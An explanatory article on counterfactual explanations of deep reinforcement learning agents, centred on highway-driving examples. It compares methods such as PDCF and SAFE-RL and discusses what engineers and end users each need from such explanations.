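# Counterfactual explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents: what end users and engineers each need

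## What a counterfactual explanation of a learned policy is, and who asks for one

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network by trial and error to act in ways that earn the most reward. Agents trained this way play video games, steer robots and drive simulated cars. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. The rule consists of so many numerical weights that nobody can understand it by inspecting them. A counterfactual explanation states, without describing the weights, what would have to be different for the agent to act otherwise, or what would have happened if it had.

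Two groups want such explanations. Engineers, who build, test or repair the agent, want to find its faults. End users, who ride in a vehicle it controls, supervise it or work beside it, want to know what it will do next and whether to rely on it. One explanation may not serve both groups.

### A scene on the highway

An agent is driving a simulated car at 110 km/h in the right lane of a highway with two lanes running the same way. A truck 40 metres ahead is doing 80 km/h, and in the left lane a car 15 metres behind the agent is doing 120. The agent can speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lanes, and it slows down.

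The state is the description of this moment that the network receives: here the positions and speeds of the vehicles, in many video games the pixels on the screen. The action is "slow down". After each action the simulator moves on by a fraction of a second and returns a new state and a reward, a number whose rule the designers fixed in advance (say, a little for every second at high speed and a large penalty for a crash). An episode is one complete run, from the start of the drive to a crash or a time limit. In a survey of counterfactuals for this kind of agent, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, write the return, the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible, as

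$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1}\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Slowing down costs the agent some reward at once. Holding its speed would bring the crash penalty in just under five seconds, when the gap to the truck runs out.

Three training algorithms recur in the experiments. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the return from each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly and limits each update so that the new policy stays near the old one (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy together with an estimate of the expected return from each state, and makes an action more likely when it turned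 out better than that estimate. The choice of algorithm has some bearing on explanation because a DQN agent estimates a return for every action, while the policies trained by PPO and A2C give only action probabilities.

### Three kinds of counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for an agent to take a particular alternative action. Suppose a passenger wonders why their self-driving car did not overtake. One answer is a counterfactual state in which the car on the left is 35 metres back instead of 15, and the agent moves left.

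A counterfactual outcome describes what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action in the same situation. For example, if the agent had moved left, the car behind would have braked hard, and the agent would have been past the truck about eight seconds later. To produce this kind of explanation, someone resets the simulator to that moment, forces the other action and lets the policy continue driving. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a related method by van der Waa and colleagues, which runs the agent's policy and an alternative policy from the same state for a set number of steps, then lists what happens on one path but not the other.

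A counterfactual can also change a whole sequence of actions, to show which course of action would have ended differently. For example, had the agent slowed for a few seconds, let the car on the left go by, then moved left and sped up, it would have passed the truck without making anybody brake. Gajcin and Dusparic think that non-experts mostly ask about whole courses of action. A passenger may well ask why the car took this route, but hardly anyone wants to know why the steering angle changed slightly. They argue this from examples and did not test it on users, though it sounds right for continuous driving.

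A counterfactual state is a claim about the policy alone, so anyone with access to the network can check it by feeding in the changed scene. Claims about outcomes and sequences also depend on how the environment responds. For example, whether the car behind brakes in time depends on how the simulator models other drivers, so the answer is exact in a video game but more of a forecast in real traffic.

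Researchers do not use the word "counterfactual" uniformly. Gajcin and Dusparic classify comparisons of outcomes as "contrastive explanations", and Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers, reserves "counterfactual" for changes to the input. Saulières also calls the method under-represented in reinforcement learning, but bases this on the earlier survey rather than a new count.

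A "what if?" question is easy to confuse with a request for a counterfactual state. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) separates "what if?" (what would happen in a different situation) from "how to be?" (which change of input would bring about a given result). If the passenger asks "what if that car were 50 metres back?", one pass through the network gives the action, but finding out what it would take for the agent to overtake requires searching for a state in which it would.

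Gajcin and Dusparic propose counterfactuals that vary the agent's goal, its preference between objectives such as speed and safety, unexpected events, and the social expectations on it, as well as the state. In their example, a driverless taxi takes a puzzling detour, and the explanation is that it is on its way to collect a second passenger and would otherwise have taken the shorter road. Many agents, however, have no goal setting to change. An agent trained on a single fixed reward would need retraining on another before anyone could say what it would have done, so the answer would describe a different policy.

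### Searching for the changed state

The standard recipe comes from a law article. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted something that a bank could tell a rejected applicant without disclosing or explaining its algorithm. Their model sentence is that the applicant's income was £30,000, and that with £45,000 the bank would have granted the loan. To find such a sentence they hold the trained model $f$ fixed and look for a changed input $x'$ that solves

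$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the changed input, and $y'$ is the output the applicant would have preferred. The squared term is large when the model's output is far from $y'$, and $d(x, x')$ is the distance between the two inputs. In practice, one solves for $x'$, raises the weight $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$.

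Nearly everything then hangs on $d$. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes in each feature, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation, MAD):

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Measuring distance as a sum of absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. An example of what goes wrong otherwise comes from a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the search looked for changes that would bring the prediction down to the average. It proposed a grade average of minus 1.6 when it used ordinary squared distance, but with the sum of absolute changes it left the grades alone and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

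The same experiment showed that the predictions for both Black students in the table depended on race. Once the search had to treat race as one of two values, every counterfactual for these students changed it to white. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part. Similarly, in driving, an explanation that moves only the car on the left does not show that the agent ignores the truck.

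For a policy $\pi$ that picks one action from a short list, a condition replaces the squared term. The task is to find the state $s'$ closest to $s$ for which $\pi(s') = a'$, where $a'$ is the other action. This state is just across the decision boundary, the set of states where the policy switches from one action to another. If we move the left-hand car back one metre at a time and the action changes at 31 metres, the boundary is at 31 metres and the 35-metre scene is slightly past it.

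Counterfactual explanations are harder to apply to agents than to loan decisions for two reasons. First, some agents take in images. Wachter and colleagues point out that their search is essentially the one that produces adversarial perturbations, which are changes to a picture too faint to notice that still flip a network's output. The nearest counterfactual for an agent that takes in pixels may therefore look identical to the original, which is useless to a passenger, though it might alert an engineer to a problem. Second, a passenger can't move somebody else's car to change the agent's decision, whereas a loan applicant can act on the advice. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time. The third aim mostly doesn't apply to passengers, so explanations largely serve to help them predict the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic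 keep a version of the third aim for games, where a player can act within the rules. In the strategy game StarCraft, "build an army first" is usable advice about when attacking becomes the best move.

### What makes one counterfactual better than another

A search can return many changed scenes for one decision, and people choose among them by a handful of properties.

| Property | What it measures | On the highway |
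|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the changed situation does make the policy pick the other action; also the share of counterfactuals for which it does | With the left-hand car 35 metres back, the network does pick "move left" |
| Proximity | How far the counterfactual lies from the original situation | Putting that car 20 metres further back is a nearer change than putting it 200 metres further back |
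| Sparsity | How few features or pixels differ | One car's position changes and every other number stays the same |
| Plausibility | Whether the situation could occur under the rules of the road or the game | No car overlaps the truck |
| Reachability | Whether the agent's own actions can lead there from the original situation | Slowing down lets the other car go by and clears the left lane; no action of the agent makes the truck vanish |
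| Fidelity | How closely the explanation matches what the policy actually computes and does | "It slowed for the truck" scores badly if the agent slows just the same with the truck deleted |

Moving one car by 200 metres is a sparse change but not a near one, while moving ten cars by a metre each is near but not sparse. Nearness in coordinates can also mislead when a task unfolds over time. A scene with the agent just ahead of the truck differs from the original by only a few dozen metres in one position, but the agent would have to overtake the truck to get there. Gajcin and Dusparic complain that the methods they reviewed can return states that are similar in their features but "far away in execution", and they want the distance measure to account for time.

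Plausibility is hard to check for a different reason. Methods built for loan models compare a counterfactual with the training data, but an RL agent has no ready-made data set because it learned by acting. Gajcin and Dusparic found no common understanding of "realistic" even among methods for ordinary classifiers. A simulator partly solves the problem, because a scene changed only through actions the simulator allows remains possible under its rules.

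The fidelity of a counterfactual state is easier to check than that of most explanations, because running the network on it once shows whether it is valid. An explanation from a second, simpler model that stands in for the policy may be unfaithful, because the two can disagree. Winikoff and colleagues argue that an explanation which misstates the real reasons can be worse than none. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit decision explained by "employment stability" when the model never used it. According to Cheng and colleagues, the usual test of fidelity is to remove whatever the explanation marks as important and see whether the agent's performance drops. Even a valid counterfactual covers only one state, so a passenger cannot conclude from the highway example that the agent always overtakes with 35 metres to spare.

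### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

Before release, an engineer can compare the 35-metre answer with the design requirements and check whether the boundary stays sensible in rain or with a motorcycle in the left lane. After a crash, the engineer can go back through the log and look for the smallest change that would have prevented it. Either way, the answer may lead to a new reward or more training. A passenger can do none of this, but can use the answer to predict the agent's next decision and then decide whether to rely on the agent, override it, or refuse to ride.

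Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the contrast with the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They suggest that developers would want to know which parameters or input features contributed, so they could repair the system, while others would ask whether the car failed to recognise the person or determined that it had the right of way. This fits an observation by Preece and colleagues that users focus more on what a system does and developers on how it is built. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025) repeats that observation in a study of dairy farmers and their software suppliers. Some counterfactuals would interest both groups. For example, finding that the car stops for the same person in the same place in daylight would give engineers a lead and everyone else a partial answer.

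*IEEE P7001* (2021) presents a draft standard for the transparency of autonomous systems that divides stakeholders differently, into five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The draft does not count designers and developers as stakeholders, because it treats them as the people who apply the standard and stakeholders as the people who benefit from it. Certifiers and accident investigators do, however, carry out part of the engineer's work. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. For end users, as Winikoff and colleagues summarise the scale, level 3 requires answers to "why?" about specific cases and level 4 requires answers to "what if?". The draft's example of a "what if?" question is a person living with a care robot who asks what it would do if they fell down.

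People also move between groups. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people adopted the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles other than their own. For example, a safety driver who supervises a test car in the morning is an end user, but when the same driver files fault reports in the afternoon, the role is close to an engineer's.

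For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Some twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described what their organisations had deployed. Machine learning engineers were the most common audience for explanations, which they used to debug models and audit them before release. Domain experts such as loan officers came next. Of the eight deployments in the paper's summary table, six used scores of how much each input counted. Only one used counterfactuals, in a system for applications to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and the table lists its audience as machine learning engineers. The organisation's engineers compared the robustness of models by the average distance from original inputs to their counterfactuals. The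 organisation also hoped to use counterfactuals to show applicants how to correct their forms.

The interviewees gave practical reasons why so little reached end users. Explanations often clashed with what domain experts believed, some were too slow to compute on the spot, some risked leaking private data, and plausible counterfactuals were hard to find. The organisations were still interested in counterfactuals because they thought end users would find them easy to understand, but Bhatt and colleagues did not test this. In their eight cases, the models score or classify one input at a time rather than acting over many steps. Many of the organisations also belonged to one network, the Partnership on AI.

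Practice has probably changed since then. Interviewees in *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) described using explanations both for debugging and to raise end users' trust, whereas earlier surveys had found mainly debugging. However, in the experiment in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers had to write explanations for people such as nurses and patients. Most could use the explanation software competently, but most wrote explanations that their intended readers would not have understood. Written policies requiring explanations made the developers more compliant but did little to improve the quality of their explanations.

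## A highway driving agent explained by moving the other cars

If an agent takes in a list of car positions, you can change one number and run the network again to find out how far back the left-hand car would have to be before the agent overtakes. But many driving agents take in pictures, in which no single pixel represents the distance to a car. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called PDCF, which uses a second, smaller network that imitates the agent but takes in positions and speeds. PDCF searches for counterfactual states on the smaller network, draws each one as a picture, and feeds the picture to the original agent to see whether its action changes.

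They applied it to DQN, PPO and A2C agents in three simulated tasks. On the highway, the agent drives among other cars on a road with several lanes. In the roundabout it has to get through circulating traffic, and in the Atari game Pong it moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The driving agents choose among five actions: "Left", "Right", "Faster", "Slower" and "Idle", which means keeping both lane and speed. Their reward is

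$$R(s,a) = \frac{u - u_{min}}{u_{max} - u_{min}} - \beta \times \mathit{collision}$$

where $u$ is the agent's speed and $\beta$ sets the penalty for a crash. With speed limits of 70 and 120 km/h, for example, driving at 110 earns 0.8 per step. Nothing in this reward mentions lanes, gaps or courtesy to other drivers. Whatever the agent does about them, it learned from speed and crashes alone, which is one reason to want an explanation of it.

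### Why a search over pixels turns up noise

The agent receives the last four frames, each 128 by 64 pixels, which makes 32,768 brightness values. The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed looks for the nearest input that changes the action. Say that brightness runs from 0 to 1, and compare two ways of changing the picture. One way is to shift every pixel by 0.01, up or down, whichever favours the new action. Nobody would see the difference. The Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes, comes to

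$$\sqrt{32768 \times 0.01^2} \approx 1.8$$

The other way is to move a car. If the car covers 40 pixels, this erases 40 pixels and paints 40 others in each of the four frames. In total, 320 pixels change by as much as 1 each, which gives a distance of about 18.

The faint change is ten times nearer and can affect the network's output just as much. A network responds to small changes roughly in proportion, so the effects of separate pixels add up. Changing 32,768 pixels by 0.01 gives the same total change as turning 328 pixels from black to white, and every one of those small changes pushes the network towards the new action, whereas many of the pixel changes from moving a car do not. A search that minimises distance will therefore pick the faint change, producing an adversarial example, an unnoticeable change of the kind Wachter and colleagues had already linked to their search. In *SAFE*,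 a related method for photographs of real roads, Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023) also reject gradient searches on images because they yield adversarial examples. They attribute these to the non-linearity of deep networks, though the arithmetic above requires only that a network be close to linear.

Two earlier methods avoid the noise by training an image generator to produce whole new frames. Olson and colleagues' generator works through the agent's internal representation of a frame, while Huber and colleagues' translates a frame that leads to one action into a frame that leads to another. But these generators can draw things that the game or the road does not allow. When Samadi and colleagues ran both methods, Olson's drew a Pong screen with two paddles for the same player, and Huber's put two cars beside the road.

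A search over a list of vehicle positions and speeds can only move cars or change their speeds. A person can see or read either change, so it is much less likely to go unnoticed.

### Teaching a small network to imitate the agent

The first of PDCF's four steps is to train an agent on images in the usual way, with any deep RL algorithm. Samadi and colleagues call this agent the teacher.

The next step is to train the small network, the student, to imitate the teacher, a method called policy distillation. The driving student takes in 24 numbers, which give the vehicles' positions and speeds along and across the road. The Pong student takes in 16, which give the positions of the paddles and the ball. Both students have two hidden layers of 256 units and are much smaller than their teachers. This training is possible because the simulator supplies both a picture of each moment and a list of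 the objects in it. Each training example pairs the list with the teacher's scores for all the actions, computed from the picture.

The teacher's scores contain more information than its chosen action alone. If the teacher gave "Faster" 0.48 and "Left" 0.45, the student can learn that the two actions were nearly tied. Counterfactual states lie where the top scores are close, so a student trained only on the chosen actions would be less useful for finding them.

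Samadi and colleagues compare three loss functions for the imitation. Mean squared error makes the student's scores match the teacher's numerically. Negative log-likelihood rewards the student for giving high probability to the teacher's top action. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) loss compares the two networks' whole probability distributions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \sum_{i} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{v_i^T}{\tau}\right) \ln \frac{\mathrm{softmax}(v_i^T/\tau)}{\mathrm{softmax}(v_i^S)}$$

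Here $v_i^T$ and $v_i^S$ are the teacher's and the student's scores for example $i$, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. A temperature $\tau$ below 1 shifts the teacher's probabilities toward the highest-scoring actions. Samadi and colleagues set it to 0.7 for PPO and A2C and to 0.01 for DQN. At 0.01, two actions with estimated returns of 10.00 and 9.95 have odds of about 150 to 1. The DQN student therefore gets a clear signal about which action scored highest, but loses most of the information about how close the second-best action was.

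When the students drove or played on their own, they earned between 93% and 109% of their teachers' average reward with the best of the three losses for each case. The loss mattered most for the DQN agent in Pong, where the teacher averaged 19.26 points. Its KL student averaged 21.00, the maximum score in a game, while the student trained on squared error averaged 5.55. The loss probably mattered so much here because a DQN's estimates for different actions are often close together, so a tiny error can reverse their order.

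Samadi and colleagues read the similar scores as a sign that distillation succeeded, but comparing rewards can't establish that the student changes its action in the same places as the teacher, which PDCF requires. Two drivers can make different decisions and finish with the same score, and a student that beats its teacher at Pong clearly acts differently from the teacher.

### Searching on the student, checking on the teacher

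The third step is the search. Write $\sigma$ for the list of positions and speeds, $M^S$ for the student and $\tilde{a}$ for the action someone wants to see. The search looks for the changed list

$$\tilde{\sigma}^* = \arg\min_{\tilde{\sigma}} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda \bigl(M^S(\tilde{\sigma}) - \tilde{a}\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{dist}(\sigma, \tilde{\sigma})$$

by following the student's gradients, which show how its output would respond to a small change in each number. This is the formula from the loan example, with a vehicle list in place of an applicant's details.

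One difference is that Samadi and colleagues use Euclidean distance instead of the sum of absolute changes, which favours sparse changes, even though they say they prefer such changes. The Euclidean distance is 20 both for moving one car by 20 metres and for moving four cars by 10 metres each, since $\sqrt{4 \times 10^2} = 20$. The sum of absolute changes would be 20 for the single move and 40 for the four moves. A passenger would surely find the single move easier to understand.

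The last step is to draw the changed list as a picture $\tilde{s}^*$ and give it to the teacher $M^T$. Because the teacher takes in four frames, the drawing has to show a moved car in consistent positions over all of them. A counterfactual counts as valid only if

$$M^T(s) \neq M^T(\tilde{s}^*) = M^S(\tilde{\sigma}^*)$$

The teacher must act differently than it did in the original scene, and the student must choose the same action as the teacher. A candidate fails if the teacher repeats its original action or switches to one the student did not predict.

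The student and the teacher agree about the changed action in every scene that passes this check, which answers the usual objection to a simpler stand-in. However, the check does not establish that the scene is the nearest one in which the teacher changes its action. Suppose the teacher moves left once the car in that lane is 25 metres back, but the student moves left only once it is 31 metres back. The search stops just past 31 metres, where the teacher also moves left, so the counterfactual passes. An engineer who took 31 metres for the agent's decision boundary would be off by six metres. Moving the car in small steps and running the teacher each time would show the error, but would require a few more drawings.

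### How PDCF compared with the image generators

Samadi and colleagues ran PDCF and the two image generators five times on each of the same nine combinations of agent and task, and averaged the results. Each cell below gives the share of counterfactuals that were valid, then the share of pixels that differed from the original picture.

| Task | Agent | Olson's generator | Huber's generator | PDCF |
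|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | DQN | 99.82%, 99.27% | 73.88%, 79.50% | 87.38%, 1.78% |
| Highway | PPO | 80.59%, 88.60% | 75.19%, 73.38% | 97.38%, 1.94% |
| Highway | A2C | 88.38%, 89.28% | 78.05%, 59.25% | 97.38%, 1.51% |
| Roundabout | DQN | training failed | 81.65%, 100% | 60.63%, 0.51% |
| Roundabout | PPO | training failed | 73.14%, 100% | 86.75%, 0.43% |
| Roundabout | A2C | training failed | 28.08%, 100% | 68.00%, 0.35% |
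| Pong | DQN | 91.81%, 95.58% | 66.25%, 56.80% | 89.27%, 0.11% |
| Pong | PPO | 71.28%, 91.97% | 85.04%, 82.33% | 91.77%, 0.14% |
| Pong | A2C | 95.64%, 92.76% | 67.87%, 80.09% | 76.00%, 0.15% |

PDCF changed at most 2% of the pixels, while the generators changed at least 56%. The gap arises because PDCF redraws the same scene with a few cars moved, whereas a generator produces every pixel anew and rarely matches its original value exactly.

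PDCF had the highest validity in five of the nine cases. Olson's generator scored higher for the DQN agent on the highway and for the DQN and A2C agents in Pong. For the DQN agent in the roundabout, PDCF reached 60.63%, against 81.65% for Huber's generator, so about two in five of PDCF's counterfactuals there were not valid for the agent they were meant to explain.

Poor imitation could explain that, since the DQN students in the roundabout earned only 89% to 94% of their teacher's reward. But 32% of the A2C counterfactuals also failed, even though all the A2C students there earned at least 97%. This supports the concern about using reward to judge distillation. The winning figure for Huber's generator also needs some caution, because in the roundabout the generator changed every pixel by a very small amount on average (0.014 for the DQN agent, against 2.739 on the highway). Some of its successes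 may come from a faint tint over the whole picture, which would make them more like adversarial noise than moved cars.

The weight $\lambda$ decides how hard the search tries to change the action compared with how hard it tries to stay close to the original. For the PPO agent on the highway, Samadi and colleagues report:

| $\lambda$ | Valid | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97.38% | 1.94% |
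| 0.5 | 84.00% | 1.43% |
| 0.1 | 22.25% | 0.43% |

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the search usually stops before it reaches the decision boundary. The pictures look similar to the original, but nearly four in five of them explain nothing because the agent would not have acted as claimed. The A2C agent was less sensitive to $\lambda$, with 93.75% of its highway counterfactuals still valid at 0.5 and 47.88% at 0.1. Users can avoid much of this problem by starting with a low $\lambda$ and raising it until the teacher's action changes. The formula, which takes a maximum over $\lambda$, describes much the same procedure.

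Samadi and colleagues also compare how realistic the pictures are, using three automatic measures, and write that PDCF was best on all of them. Their table shows that this is true of only one, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the general look of generated and real images. PDCF was best on it in all nine cases, which is expected because the same program draws both sets of pictures. PDCF was best in only three cases on LPIPS, which measures how different two images look to people, and last in all nine on the Inception Score, which measures quality and variety. Neither of these two measures was made for diagrams of coloured boxes on a road, so the poor results may not matter much.

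Samadi and colleagues make the bolder claim that PDCF is the first method to guarantee plausibility. It does guarantee that cars look like cars and that Pong has the right number of paddles. But its search formula has no term for the rules of the road, so it doesn't keep cars off the verge, stop them from overlapping, or limit their speed. A simulator could reject scenes with these faults afterwards. The examples in the paper look sensible, but Samadi and colleagues don't report how many of the others do.

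PDCF also needs a list of objects to search over and a program that can turn a changed list back into the agent's pictures. Driving simulators provide both. An engineer with camera recordings from a real car starts with neither, and would have to train further networks to translate between pictures and lists. Samadi and colleagues leave that for future work.

### Four answers to one "Faster"

In one highway scene, the A2C agent chose "Faster". Samadi and colleagues used PDCF to find a counterfactual for each of the other four actions. Arrows on the cars show sideways movement, which a viewer can interpret as an intention to change lanes.

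| Action wanted | How the scene differs |
|---|---|
| "Left" | The car ahead is closer and is drifting to the right |
| "Idle" | The cars ahead and in the left lane are closer and are drifting to the left |
| "Right" | Cars block the lane ahead and the lane to the left |
| "Slower" | A car behind is drifting to the right, and a car in front is drifting to the left |

Samadi and colleagues conclude that the agent's policy is rational, because the changes needed to alter its decision are reasonable. This is easy to accept for "Left" and "Right", because a car getting closer is a reason to go round it, and the agent does so on the side with space.

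The counterfactual for "Slower" is harder to interpret, because drivers seldom slow down for a car behind them. Perhaps the agent has learned something odd about cars behind it, or perhaps the search moved that car unnecessarily, since a small extra shift adds little to the Euclidean distance. An engineer could test this by putting the rear car back where it was and running the teacher again. If the agent still slows down, moving the rear car was unnecessary, and a picture without that car would serve a passenger better.

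One scene is also weak evidence for judging a whole policy, especially when the people judging the changes look for reasons only after seeing them. A stricter test would be to write down beforehand which changes should make a sound driver act differently, then count how often the counterfactuals match over a few hundred scenes.

### Time-to-collision, for engineers

Samadi and colleagues say counterfactual explanations could benefit three groups. Engineers would get help debugging rare failures, end users would have reason to trust the agent, and legal authorities could check compliance with the "right to explanation" that they find in the European Union's data protection law. They support these claims with earlier literature and their own reading of example scenes. No engineers, end users or lawyers took part in the study. They also propose two concrete uses for the counterfactuals.

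The one for engineers relies on time-to-collision (TTC), the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their speed. It equals the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the last section's highway scene, the truck is 40 metres ahead and the agent is 30 km/h faster, which is 8.3 metres per second:

$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{40\ \text{m}}{8.3\ \text{m/s}} \approx 4.8\ \text{s}$$

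The car in the left lane is 15 metres behind and gaining at 10 km/h, which gives a time to collision (TTC) of 5.4 seconds. In the counterfactual, it is 35 metres behind, the TTC is 12.6 seconds, and the agent moves left. Seconds are more useful than metres for comparing scenes, because a 20-metre gap that is ample in a traffic jam is alarmingly short at 120 km/h.

If an engineer generates many counterfactuals and converts each into TTCs, the values cluster around the point where the agent switches to a different action. Samadi and colleagues do this for a scene in which the DQN, PPO and A2C agents all choose "Faster". The DQN agent keeps a longer TTC to the car ahead than the other two, so they infer that it is the most cautious. The A2C agent changes lanes only when the TTC to the car ahead is extremely small.

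They suggest repairing the A2C agent by raising its discount factor $\gamma$ closer to 1, so that it stops waiting until the last moment to avoid a crash. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a crash on the tenth step from now has a weight of only $0.8^9 \approx 0.13$ in the return, so the agent has little reason to avoid it yet. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight is $0.99^9 \approx 0.91$.

Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ may not be the right repair. A late lane change could come from a short-sighted discount factor, but it could equally come from a crash penalty that is too small, too little training in dense traffic, or a reward function that does not reward a comfortable margin. The counterfactuals show where the boundary is, but not which of these causes put it there. The student may also have introduced part of the boundary. Samadi and colleagues did not retrain the A2C agent with a higher $\gamma$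 and measure the boundary again over many scenes, which would have tested the repair directly.

They also suggest a larger collision penalty for the DQN agent, which is puzzling because they have just described it as the more cautious one. They did not try this either. If the description is right, a larger penalty would probably make the agent even more cautious, and slower. They may simply have named the wrong agent, but an engineer who followed the advice as written would be changing an agent with no diagnosed fault.

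The proposal still makes sense for engineers, who have the simulator, can generate as many scenes as they like and can retrain the agent. It gives them a number to compare with a design requirement, such as a minimum of three seconds before any lane change. But it still lacks an example of somebody finding a fault this way, repairing it and measuring the improvement.

### If-then rules, for end users

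A passenger can hardly study hundreds of counterfactuals, so Samadi and colleagues propose condensing them into rules for end users. They collect the counterfactual scenes with the action that goes with each, describe every scene by three TTCs (to the vehicles on the left, ahead and on the right), and fit a decision tree. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, and you can read each path from the first test to a final answer as an if-then rule.

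Coppens and colleagues had earlier extracted rules from records of an agent's normal behaviour. Samadi and colleagues object that an agent may spend little of its normal driving near its decision boundaries, so such records are poor evidence of where its action changes. Counterfactuals lie near these boundaries by construction.

They print two rules for the PPO agent on the highway:

| Rule | TTC left | TTC ahead | TTC right | Action |
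|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 7.34 s | below 5.96 s | below 9.64 s | "Right" |
| 2 | below 10.48 s | below 4.23 s | below 3.5 s | "Left" |

They can be tried out on an agent in the middle lane of three. A truck 40 metres ahead is 10 metres per second slower than the agent, so the time to collision (TTC) is 4 seconds. In the left lane, a car 20 metres behind is 4 metres per second faster, so its TTC is 5 seconds. In the right lane, a van 24 metres ahead is 8 metres per second slower, so its TTC is 3 seconds.

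Rule 1 applies because 5 is below 7.34, 4 is below 5.96 and 3 is below 9.64, so the agent should move right. Rule 2 also applies because 5 is below 10.48, 4 is below 4.23 and 3 is below 3.5, so the agent should move left. A passenger who relied on the rules would expect the car to move both right and left, and there is a vehicle a few seconds from impact on each side.

Two complete paths of one decision tree cannot contradict each other like this, because where they split, one takes the cases below a threshold and the other takes the rest, so no scene can follow both. The printed rules contain only "below" conditions and nothing that separates them, so they cannot be the whole tree, or even two correct and complete branches of it. The most likely cause is a misprint. If rule 1 required more than 9.64 seconds on the right, and rule 2 more than 10.48 seconds on the left, each would sensibly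 send the car towards the free lane. Neither rule would then cover the scene with the truck and the van, and the passenger would need another rule for being boxed in.

Samadi and colleagues call the rules "straightforward and transparent enough for the end-users" to follow the agent's reasoning. Short rules with familiar words and plain numbers can look clear even when they are wrong, and trying these on a single scene shows that they don't work as printed. A trial with a few end users might well have revealed the problem before publication.

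Even with the signs corrected, the rules are several steps removed from the agent. The student imitates the teacher, the counterfactuals come from the student, and the tree summarises the counterfactuals after reducing each scene to three numbers. The counterfactuals have been checked against the teacher, but nobody has checked the thresholds that the tree adds. Samadi and colleagues admit to considerable simplification and don't report how often the rules match what the teacher does. This would be easy to measure by running the teacher through a few thousand ordinary scenes and counting the matches. Ordinary scenes are also what a passenger sees most of the time, and a tree built only from borderline cases may predict them badly even if it describes the borderline cases well. The focus on borderline cases that makes the tree useful to an engineer could therefore make it less useful to a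 passenger.

In practice, a passenger also cannot work out three TTCs by looking through the window. A display could show the TTCs or a message such as "moving right: lane clear for ten seconds". Only a study with passengers could establish whether that would help anyone to predict the car or decide when to take over.

### Back to pictures with SAFE-RL

The same group's next method, *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024), drops the student and returns to image generators. It guides the generator with a saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the input that most influenced the agent's decision. The method needs no list of objects, but it needs the agent's internal weights to compute the map, whereas PDCF only needs to observe the teacher's actions. This could be a problem for an outside investigator whom the manufacturer allows only to run the agent, though not for engineers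 who own it.

The generator takes in the four frames $s$, their saliency map $m$ and the action wanted, and returns altered frames $s'$ with a predicted saliency map $m'$. Training rewards it for frames that look real and produce the wanted action, and for being able to turn them back into the originals. Two further terms bring in the saliency map:

$$\mathcal{L}_{fuse} = \lVert (s - s') \odot (1 - m) \rVert_1 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{pred} = \lVert m' - M(s') \rVert_1$$

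The first term, which comes from Samadi and colleagues' earlier work on road photographs, penalizes the generator more for changing pixels that mattered less. The penalty is a tenth of the change for a pixel with a saliency of 0.9 and nine tenths for one with a saliency of 0.1. The second term compares the predicted map with the true map $M(s')$ of the altered frames, so that the generator learns where the agent's attention would go next.

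Samadi and colleagues tested what each term contributes by training versions without one or both terms for the DQN agent on the highway. With neither term, 77.43% of the counterfactuals were valid and 78.23% of the pixels changed. The first term alone cut the changed pixels to 55.47%, and the second alone raised validity to 94.51%. Using both terms gave 100% validity with 57.90% of the pixels changed.

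The two papers report the same figures for the older generators on the highway, the roundabout and Pong, so SAFE-RL and PDCF can be roughly compared, though Samadi and colleagues do not make this comparison. In PDCF's worst case, the DQN agent in the roundabout, SAFE-RL raises validity from 60.63% to 100%, but for the A2C agent in the same task validity falls from 68.00% to 60.00%. SAFE-RL also changes 45% to 61% of the pixels in these three tasks, while PDCF changed less than 2%. On two harder Atari games, Space Invaders and Ms Pacman, only 39% to 57% of SAFE-RL's counterfactuals were valid. Olson's generator reached 100% in those games for two of the three agents, but it did so by producing the same scenes repeatedly.

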